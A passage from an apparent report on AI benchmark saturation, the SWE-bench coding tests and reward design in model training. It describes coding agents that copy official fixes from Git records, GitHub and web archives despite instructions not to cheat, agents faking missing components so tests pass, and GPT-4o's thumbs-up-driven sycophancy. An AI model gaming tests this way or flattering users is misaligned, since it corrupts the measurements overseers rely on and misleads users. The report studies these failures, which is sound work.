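Akhtar and colleagues then fitted a regression on many properties at once, including citations, languages, answer format and who wrote the questions. Older tests and tests with fewer questions were more saturated, and these two effects were the most consistent. The regression explained 88 per cent of the variation in the index, but a model with many variables can fit 60 data points closely without identifying the real causes.

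The effect of test size is also partly built into the index. If the scores in the worked example stayed at 92 and 90 per cent but the test had 100,000 questions instead of 1,000, the index would fall from 0.93 to 0.46. Larger tests can detect smaller differences, but this follows from the formula and would be true of any set of benchmarks.

The effect of age is harder to interpret. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise for a fixed test until the leading models' scores converge, but acknowledge that their data can't identify the cause. Real progress would also make scores converge, because the best models of 2025 will tend to score near the ceiling of a test that was hard in 2020 even if no developer tuned for it. Separating the two explanations would require fresh questions of the same difficulty, as in the retests described earlier.

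Tests with more citations were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after allowing for age, so popularity itself seemed to add little. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests seemed to be less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated despite long exposure.

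Its most surprising claim is that keeping a test private doesn't prevent saturation. The evidence for this is weak, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation from 50 to 25 per cent, two or more of the four private tests would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and the study would probably find no difference.

Keeping a test private is meant to stop models from scoring well by having seen the answers, but it doesn't stop them from getting better at the task. A private test on which five excellent models all score 97 per cent has saturated, though its scores may be more trustworthy than those on a public test that hasn't saturated.

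### Why tests retire

The most welcome reason to retire a test is that models have mastered it. Akhtar and colleagues list GPT-2's 6.9 per cent as the best score on the MATH benchmark when it came out in 2021. The top five models they list for MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH questions, score between 98.2 and 99.2 per cent. They also list contamination as a known problem with this test, so some of those points may come from memorised answers. But leading models did about as well on newly written problems in the retest of school mathematics, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the rise.

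A test can also lose its power to distinguish between models before they master it. LiveBench is one example, and GPQA Diamond, the science test that Artificial Analysis dropped in September 2026, may be another. Akhtar and colleagues list its top five scores as ranging from 82.9 to 87.7 per cent, which gives an index of about 0.8, even though the best model still missed about an eighth of the questions.

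Adding questions can restore a benchmark's ability to distinguish between models with similar scores. Telling a model that scores 92 per cent from one that scores 90 takes about 1,600 questions at the usual 5 per cent significance level, if chance affects the two scores independently. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number. Questions that every leading model gets right add little, so adding a few hundred harder ones may be more efficient.

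A third reason is defects, which were documented in 40 of the 60 benchmarks and included wrong answers, ambiguous questions and leaks into training data. If the answer key is wrong on 5 per cent of questions, a model that is always right will score about 95 per cent, and one that scores 98 per cent has probably learned some of the mistakes. Fixing or dropping such a test can make the top score lower but more accurate. The best-known recent example is the coding test SWE-bench Verified, whose checks sometimes rejected correct programs.

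Finally, even a good test may be replaced because people want to measure something else. Question-and-answer tests suited models that mainly answered questions, but companies now also use models to write reports, fill in spreadsheets and run software.

### The January 2026 index revision

Saturation and changing interests both led Artificial Analysis to release version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index in January 2026. The new version dropped MMLU-Pro, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the mathematics contest AIME 2025. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, leading models had become too good at the older tests for the results to help buyers choose between them, and the new version put more weight on work that people are paid to do.

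Three tests replaced them. In GDPval-AA, models produce documents, slides and spreadsheets for tasks from 44 occupations. AA-Omniscience tests knowledge, and CritPt tests physics. The best model on CritPt, GPT-5.2, scored only 11.5 per cent.

As a result, the top score on the index fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported. No model had lost any ability. The leaders, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were all on the market before the revision and were now scored on a different set of tests. Replacing a few tests can cause a drop of this size. For example, if a model scores 90 on three of ten equally weighted tests and 15 on their replacements, its average falls by 22.5 points.

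By the autumn, none of the three new tests was still in the index in its January form. AA-Omniscience and CritPt had changed as described earlier, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists GDPval-AA among the tests that no longer count towards the index.

The index's falls in January and October came with changes of version, so they are not evidence that ability reverts to a mean. On CritPt, the best score in January was 11.5 per cent, and in October Claude Opus 5.5 reached 61 per cent on the hard part of the new version.

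## Case history: the SWE-bench coding tests, 2023 to 2026

Scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of model launches. OpenAI had helped create the test but stopped endorsing it 18 months after its release. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation about five months later. Because the tasks are public, outsiders have been able to estimate how much of the scores came from ability and how much from faulty tasks, memorisation and copying.

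### How a real bug becomes a task

A team including Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and Ofir Press released the original SWE-bench in 2023. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task began as an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request. A programmer later resolved the issue with a code change that included tests to check that the new code worked.

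OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how this becomes a task for an AI agent. The agent gets the text of the issue and the project as it stood before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The grader then runs two sets of tests, and the edited code must pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the official fix, so it checks whether the agent has solved the issue. The second set passes both before and after the fix, so it catches edits that break something else.

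For example, one issue is that the web framework Django queries its database during login even when the username is missing. The official fix adds two lines that stop the login early. An agent can fix the problem differently as long as the tests pass.

This makes grading automatic, and the tasks are real work. But the programmers wrote their tests to check one particular fix, and that fix is on the public web.

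### From 1,699 problems to 500

In 2024 OpenAI asked 93 software developers to review 1,699 random SWE-bench problems. Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious flaw. They flagged 38.3 per cent for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject correct solutions. In all, OpenAI dropped 68.3 per cent. From the roughly 540 left, it chose 500, keeping as many as possible of the problems that would take a programmer over an hour and picking the rest at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 would take over an hour, and 196 would take less than 15 minutes.

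OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16 per cent of the original test. Scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from choosing easier problems. Results at the time depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. With different scaffolds, GPT-4 scored from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent on a smaller version of the test.

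OpenAI used the new test in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, and other developers reported their models' scores on it at release. OpenAI had warned from the start that the internet text used to train models probably contained some of the answers.

### The February 2026 audit

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the flawed problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description did not mention.

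One of the flawed problems comes from Pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code. A user complained that its diagram-drawing tool ignored type hints, the notes in a program that specify what kind of value a variable holds. If the code marked *a* as a string, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String". The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention the name. An agent's code could draw every diagram correctly and still fail, because the tests crash before checking any diagram if they can't find a function with that name.

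The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of all 500, so if no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The rise from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, though only six points, would then have removed over two-thirds of the failures that better coding could fix.

But 83.6 per cent was not a ceiling. These are later scores for Anthropic's models, as compiled by R&D World (2026), along with their scores on SWE-bench Pro:

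| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |

Mythos 5's score of 95.5 per cent means it failed about 22 problems, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed what the tests required from each project's conventions, remembered the official fixes or found them during the test.

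### Remembered fixes

OpenAI first suspected memorisation when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company's staff considered almost impossible. One required a new Django setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the setting and roughly when Django had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem for up to 15 rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact fix when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that an official fix had deleted, which is weaker evidence because those lines were in the project's public code before the fix. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so its results don't show how much memorisation raised scores.

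Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
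| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 problems) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The new names caused most of the drop in scores. The Gemini model was tested on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its drop of 14.4 points is probably larger than it would be on the full test.

The disguise might make any problem harder. Chen and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5.4-mini 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 17.3 per cent, or only 19 problems, both with and without the disguise. If its score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer problems, a difference that chance could easily hide.

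Even if the drop is entirely due to familiarity, the models needn't have memorised the fixes. A programmer who knows Django well would also work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it. A model's knowledge of Django is useful to people who work with Django, though less so to a company whose code the model has never seen. The models still kept about 75 to 92 per cent of their original scores.

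### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI had released a harder test in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SWE-Bench Pro* as an attempt to capture the complex problems that companies face. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. People added requirements to each task description so that agents would know names such as `get_annotation`. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that the top four models were the same as on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores were much lower.

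In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers report Pro instead of Verified. When it questioned models, it had found fewer remembered fixes on Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also adopted Pro for its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared the developers' own figures with results from a single scaffold. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7 to 53.4 per cent in the developers' figures, but Opus led by 56.7 to 50.5 on the common scaffold. GPT-5.4 did better with OpenAI's own coding software, so the common scaffold may have put it at a disadvantage.

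By the summer, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* announced another audit. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4 per cent of the test. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

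According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task's description asked for one space, but its hidden test expected two. Some broken tasks can still be passed. The engineers judged that 9.4 per cent of all the tasks had tests too weak to catch incomplete solutions, which would make them too easy. A model that scores 80.3 per cent fails 144 tasks, so it must pass at least 105 of the 249 judged broken.

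### Looking up the answers

An agent that didn't remember the official fix could look for it in the project's records. Programmers use Git, a system that records every change to a project. The test's designers had set each project back to an earlier state but left later changes in the Git records, so an agent could find the fix there and copy it.

The original SWE-bench had the same leak. In January 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi noticed that a model increasingly searched for future code changes during reinforcement learning on such tasks (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). Looking up a fix earned the same reward as working it out, so training could reinforce the searching. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a similar discovery at the AI company Poolside, whose model's score on Pro jumped by about 20 points to roughly 64 per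 cent over one weekend, with no matching rise on other tests. When the researchers removed the records of later changes, the model looked for the fixes on GitHub. When they blocked GitHub, it tried web archives and sites that distribute software packages. Telling it not to cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it.

Models differed widely in how often they did this. VentureBeat reported that the data company Datacurve judged Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to have copied the fix in more than 12 per cent of the Pro attempts it reviewed. According to AI Engineer's summary of a Datacurve talk, Gemini models tried to recover fixes from the Git records about 1 per cent of the time, and GPT models never did.

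In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain of Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8. The agent judged that 63 per cent of the successful attempts had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. When Cursor removed the Git history and restricted internet access, the model's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

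Copying therefore inflated the score much less than one would expect from the 63 per cent figure. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix for about 55 per cent of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 points when it had no access to the fixes. It could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without copying. Scale AI later found a similar pattern in an unnamed leading model, which copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them.

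Copying can still make progress look faster than it is. Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, with and without these restrictions, each time with the model's highest reasoning setting:

| | Open access | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |

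Opus improved by 14.8 points over two versions with open access and by 6.0 under the restrictions, so about 40 per cent of the apparent progress remained. This may be a slight underestimate, because blocking the web also stops agents from looking up ordinary documentation.

### Competing interests and dissent

OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's loss of standing, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 per cent on the test, far behind Anthropic's best models. But Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, because some models had copied solutions. After the change, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software rose from 65 to 76 points, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Fable 5 still came first with 77.

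The companies that reported copying have interests too. Datacurve makes a rival test, although ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) notes that Datacurve published its data for others to inspect. Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, but it reported that its model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on Pro of any model it tested, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent.

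Some still defended public tests. In June, Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argued that models haven't memorised the answers to such tests, because they start near zero. The official fixes were public before SWE-bench existed, so early models had probably seen some of them and still failed. This is a good argument against attributing every score to memorisation, but it is weak evidence about later models, which may remember more. Anthropic had argued in April that memorisation did not explain the gains of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, still included Verified and Pro alongside newer coding tests.

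### What happened when Scale AI repaired the test

In October 2026, Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a corrected version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. In 228 of the repaired tasks, the fault was in the grading files or the test environment. Excluding those, the new version changed or removed 252 tasks, close to the 249 that OpenAI's engineers had called broken. The test's own makers therefore largely confirmed the scale of the problem, though the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

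They checked each change to a description by having an engineer solve the new version without having seen the original task or its official fix. They also cut agents off from the internet, removed the later Git records and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the project. The fresh copy mattered because some agents that couldn't download a missing component had made a fake one, and their solutions passed on the agent's own machine but failed in the fresh copy.

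With these routes closed, one might expect scores to fall. Instead, these are some of the results on the 642 remaining tasks:

| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% |

Most of these models are newer than those that set the summer's records, and Dan and colleagues had removed some impossible tasks, so the rise from 80.3 per cent doesn't measure progress. It does show that faulty tasks had been hiding ability. In one task, the old description led agents to report an application as "Sample.app" when the hidden test required "Sample". No system had solved it before, but five did once the description mentioned the difference. Copying had raised scores on the original test and defects had lowered them, so a score of 80 per cent could be too high or too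 low.

The repairs don't rule out the possibility that models are recalling the official fixes, which are older than the models. But models would have to remember a great many fixes for memory to explain a score of 99 per cent, and disguising the projects in the earlier experiment lowered scores by at most about a quarter.

### Why both tests lost their standing

OpenAI gave up both tests before scores reached the ceiling. The best score on Verified rose another 14.6 points after February, and the best score on Pro was still 20 points below the ceiling. The immediate reason was a loss of trust. OpenAI blamed defects and contamination for its decision on Verified. On Pro, Artificial Analysis acted because of copying, and OpenAI because of defects.

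Real improvement in the models helped expose these problems. When GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the tasks, it was hard to tell whether a failure came from a faulty test or a weak model. Once models could solve most of the sound tasks, the faulty ones made up a larger share of the failures. Dan and colleagues had missed 39 suspicious tasks when they compared the written materials, and found them only by watching strong agents fail them. More capable agents were also better at finding fixes online.

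Even if OpenAI had left the tests alone, they would probably have stopped being useful for ranking the best models within months. On the repaired version of Pro, the scores of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 differ by two tasks. The test can still separate weaker models, and scores on 51 of its hardest tasks range from 52.9 to 98.0 per cent.

This history may not be typical, because the answers to SWE-bench tasks are on the web and the agents had tools to search for them. A model taking a newly written mathematics exam can't have memorised the answers and can't look them up.

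### Did the coding ability last?

The best evidence that it did comes from the repaired test and Cursor's restricted runs, in which models kept most of their scores without access to the fixes. Results on tests with new tasks are more mixed. The Decoder reported that Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent on FrontierCode, a newer test from the AI company Cognition. The two models rank in the same order as on Verified and Pro, but their scores are far lower.

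Models also did worse on private code from the start. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the best models solved just under 45 per cent of the benchmark's public tasks but fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks from companies' private code. The models' familiarity with the public projects could explain some of that gap, but the private tasks may also be more difficult.

Low scores on newer tests don't mean models have lost the skill SWE-bench measured. Passing tests is only part of a programmer's job, and the people who maintain a project may reject working code because it is badly organised or hard to read. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, made this point in a March 2026 note, "Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main", cited by *Position* (2026). The title means that maintainers would turn down many of the solutions the benchmark counts as correct.

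## Case histories: how training rewards lost their place to others

SWE-bench lost its standing in public, where anyone could examine the tasks, but reward signals change inside companies, and outsiders usually learn about it from a technical report or an apology. A reward can lose its influence without anyone deciding to remove it, if another reward outweighs it or every answer starts to earn the same score. Developers also drop rewards, or rely on them less, when models learn to exploit them.

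### When another reward outweighs it

Developers often want several things at once, such as answers that are correct, short and polite. The usual way to combine these goals is a weighted sum. With two rewards,

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂.

A reward's influence on training depends on its weight multiplied by its spread, not on its weight alone. The spread is the standard deviation of the reward's scores across different answers to the same prompt. Training compares those answers with each other, so a reward matters only to the extent that its scores for them differ.

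Suppose the main reward has a weight of 0.8, but most answers score about the same on it. A minor reward has a weight of 0.2, and its scores vary widely.

| | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Correlation with total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Minor reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

An answer one standard deviation above average on the main reward and one below average on the minor reward has a total 0.06 below average, so training makes it less likely. The correlations with the total assume that the two rewards are uncorrelated with each other. The standard deviation of the total is then √(0.04² + 0.10²), or 0.108, and each reward's correlation with the total is its weight times its standard deviation, divided by 0.108.

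In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result and showed how it can affect a translation model. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese with separate rewards for accuracy and readability, and the readability scores varied more. The accuracy score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.65 to 0.60, while its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90. The readability formula penalises difficult Japanese words, and in one example the model avoided them by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability.

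The remedy is to rescale each reward to the same spread before adding them up. With this change, the Llama model's accuracy score rose slightly to 0.66 and its readability score to 0.69. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in the training, chose this version over the untrained model 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the version trained on the plain sum. The two other models that Ichihara and colleagues trained for Japanese still beat their starting points with the plain sum, but rescaling worked better for them too.

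Reward signals can also end up on very unequal scales by accident. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's confidence whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. The confidence measure dominated the updates by a factor of about ten.

*DVAO* (2026) describes a method called GDPO, which rescales each reward separately and then applies the developer's weights. In the example above, the correlations would become 0.97 for the main reward and 0.24 for the minor one, much more in line with the weights. But rescaling can magnify differences that no longer matter. If almost every answer already follows the required format, the few remaining lapses count as much as large differences in correctness.

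*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. The method multiplies the weight by (1 − *s*)^γ, where *s* is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets the strength of the discount. Suppose the format reward averages 0.95, the correctness reward averages 0.40, both have a weight of 1, and γ is 1. The new weights are 0.05 and 0.60. Consider an answer that is 1.5 spreads above average on format and 1 below on correctness. With the original weights, its combined advantage would be 0.5, and training would encourage it. With the new weights, its advantage is 0.075 − 0.60, or about −0.53, so training discourages it.

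In the mathematics experiments, this method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, and scores on the easier goals stayed near the levels they had already reached. This is some evidence that a model can keep what a reward taught it after the reward has lost most of its influence, although each comparison rests on one training run per method. The method can also overestimate how much the model has left to learn. If a faulty checker rejects 30 per cent of good answers, the average reward can't exceed about 0.7, so the method will keep giving weight to a skill the model has mastered.

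### When every answer earns the same reward

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

In the earlier example, in which two of eight programs pass their tests, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25 into 1.73 and −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, however important the skill is.

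This becomes more common as a model improves. With 16 attempts at a problem, these are the chances that all of them get the same result:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 16 agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

A minor reward can determine the model's updates when the main reward stops varying, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that all 16 answers are correct but half of them lose 0.01 for being slightly too long. The totals are 1.00 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers were right and half were wrong.

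In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong replace uninformative prompts by resampling. They discard the prompts on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, and keep generating answers to new prompts until the batch is full. This was the last of five changes they added to ordinary GRPO, and it raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 42 to 50 per cent, a gain of between two and three of the contest's 30 problems. The gain might have been different if they had added the changes in another order. Resampling requires generating more answers, but the model reached the same accuracy sooner with it.

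Resampling favours problems that the model sometimes solves and discards those it always fails, even though a study described earlier found that training on such problems can widen the range a model can solve. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) reports that resampling also amplifies updates unevenly and makes training less efficient. Its remedy gives extra weight to correct answers on hard prompts, which are rare and take a lot of computation to find. This improved results on seven mathematics benchmarks.

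None of these methods helps once a model solves every problem in the collection. The developer then needs harder problems, much as a leaderboard needs a harder test when the top models all score close to the maximum.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

The best-documented failure of a reward mixture in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

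OpenAI published two explanations within about a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

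A new reward can have this effect even if the old one keeps its weight. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and the developer adds a thumbs-up reward that scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer gains 0.25 and comes out 0.05 ahead. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights or the spread of its rewards.

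OpenAI's usual checks didn't catch the problem. Its offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, and most of the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and relied on the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was also a weak check on this reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings, and people who reward flattery during training will probably do the same in a trial.

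It is less certain that the new reward was the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse. Establishing the cause would require comparing versions trained with and without each change, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

Press reports put more emphasis on commercial pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the rate at which users returned had become a decisive measure of success at OpenAI. An internal team reportedly warned about a sycophantic update, but managers overrode the team. OpenAI says its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the warning came from people other than those testers, but OpenAI blames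 a badly balanced mixture of rewards, while the press account describes a company that wanted what the mixture produced.

The company promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, and to add tests for sycophancy. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI then also trained against sycophancy, scoring responses to realistic conversations for it and using the score as a reward signal. The average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic responses became 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the restored GPT-4o, so the improvement went beyond undoing the April update.

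A model trained to lower a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects, so results from outside the company that trained it are more convincing. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, based on an October 2026 report in the Wall Street Journal, mentions two such results. Researchers, including some at City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

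Many users still preferred GPT-4o. When OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, they protested, and OpenAI restored access for subscribers before withdrawing the model in February 2026. The thumbs-up signal had measured part of what users liked. OpenAI said it would change how it collected such ratings and give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it never said it had stopped using them.

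### From preference models to verifiable rewards

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 using rewards from a model of human preferences. Such models typically use the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena's ratings, so the gap between two answers' rewards predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. A preference model works for almost any kind of writing, but its reward is a single number without an explanation, and the model being trained can learn to exploit its mistakes.

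In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek chose a different reward for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, that learned from two simple rewards with equal weight. The model earned one for giving the correct final answer to a mathematics problem or writing a program that passed its tests, and the other for putting its reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

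DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using learned reward models on these tasks. It had observed that models exploit such reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the reward models would take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. Both reasons are about long training runs. A learned reward becomes less reliable as training continues, while a checker that compares an answer with a known number works the same way throughout.

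R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find such answers easier to read. DeepSeek also brought back learned reward models for general conversation. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness, and another on 106,000 labelled responses to score safety. DeepSeek used its own V3 model to label the helpfulness data, comparing each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. It also balanced the lengths of good and bad answers so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer long ones.

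Even with these precautions, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them seemed to invite exploitation. Scores at four points in R1's development, in per cent, show what the different rewards contributed:

| | After first examples | After rule-based rewards | After more examples | Final R1, with preference rewards added |
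|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Mathematics and programming improved most under the rule-based rewards. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which an AI judge compares chat answers, improved most when the preference rewards were added. Mathematics didn't get worse then, probably in part because the rule-based rewards stayed in the mixture. The improvement on ArenaHard is partly suspect because DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to label the training pairs for the preference reward, which may therefore have favoured the same kinds of answers as the benchmark's judge.

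Verifiable rewards have limits too. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking points out that checking only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and invented reasoning. The coding agents that looked up official fixes for SWE-bench tasks exploited the same kind of weakness in checking. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no comparably reliable reward for writing and hoped someone would develop one.

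### Rubrics and judges for open-ended work

Rubric rewards are meant to bring some of the clarity of a unit test to work that has no single right answer. If the criteria are weighted equally, the reward is the share that the judge model marks as met. An answer that meets six of eight earns 0.75, and a developer can see which two it missed. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that people should be able to inspect and edit the principles behind a reward, which a single learned number hides. On four tests of agreement with human preferences, its rubrics averaged 89.4, which was 5.1 points above the best open reward model of the older kind.

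A rubric can only reward what its author included. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. An AI-written rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that puts Paris in Asia receives full marks. Vague criteria cause similar problems, because an answer can meet them by mentioning the right concept while explaining it wrongly.

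Their remedy is to look for flaws in the rubric before training begins. One AI model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that it is bad. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the flaw, and the cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired answers, the resulting rubrics gave the better answer a higher score 77 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for rubrics an AI model wrote in one go. Used as training rewards, they produced the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. They still got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong, and a model in training can try far more ways to exploit a rubric than seven rounds will reveal.

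In practice, rubrics often share the reward with simpler checks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research assistants, which search for sources and write reports, on

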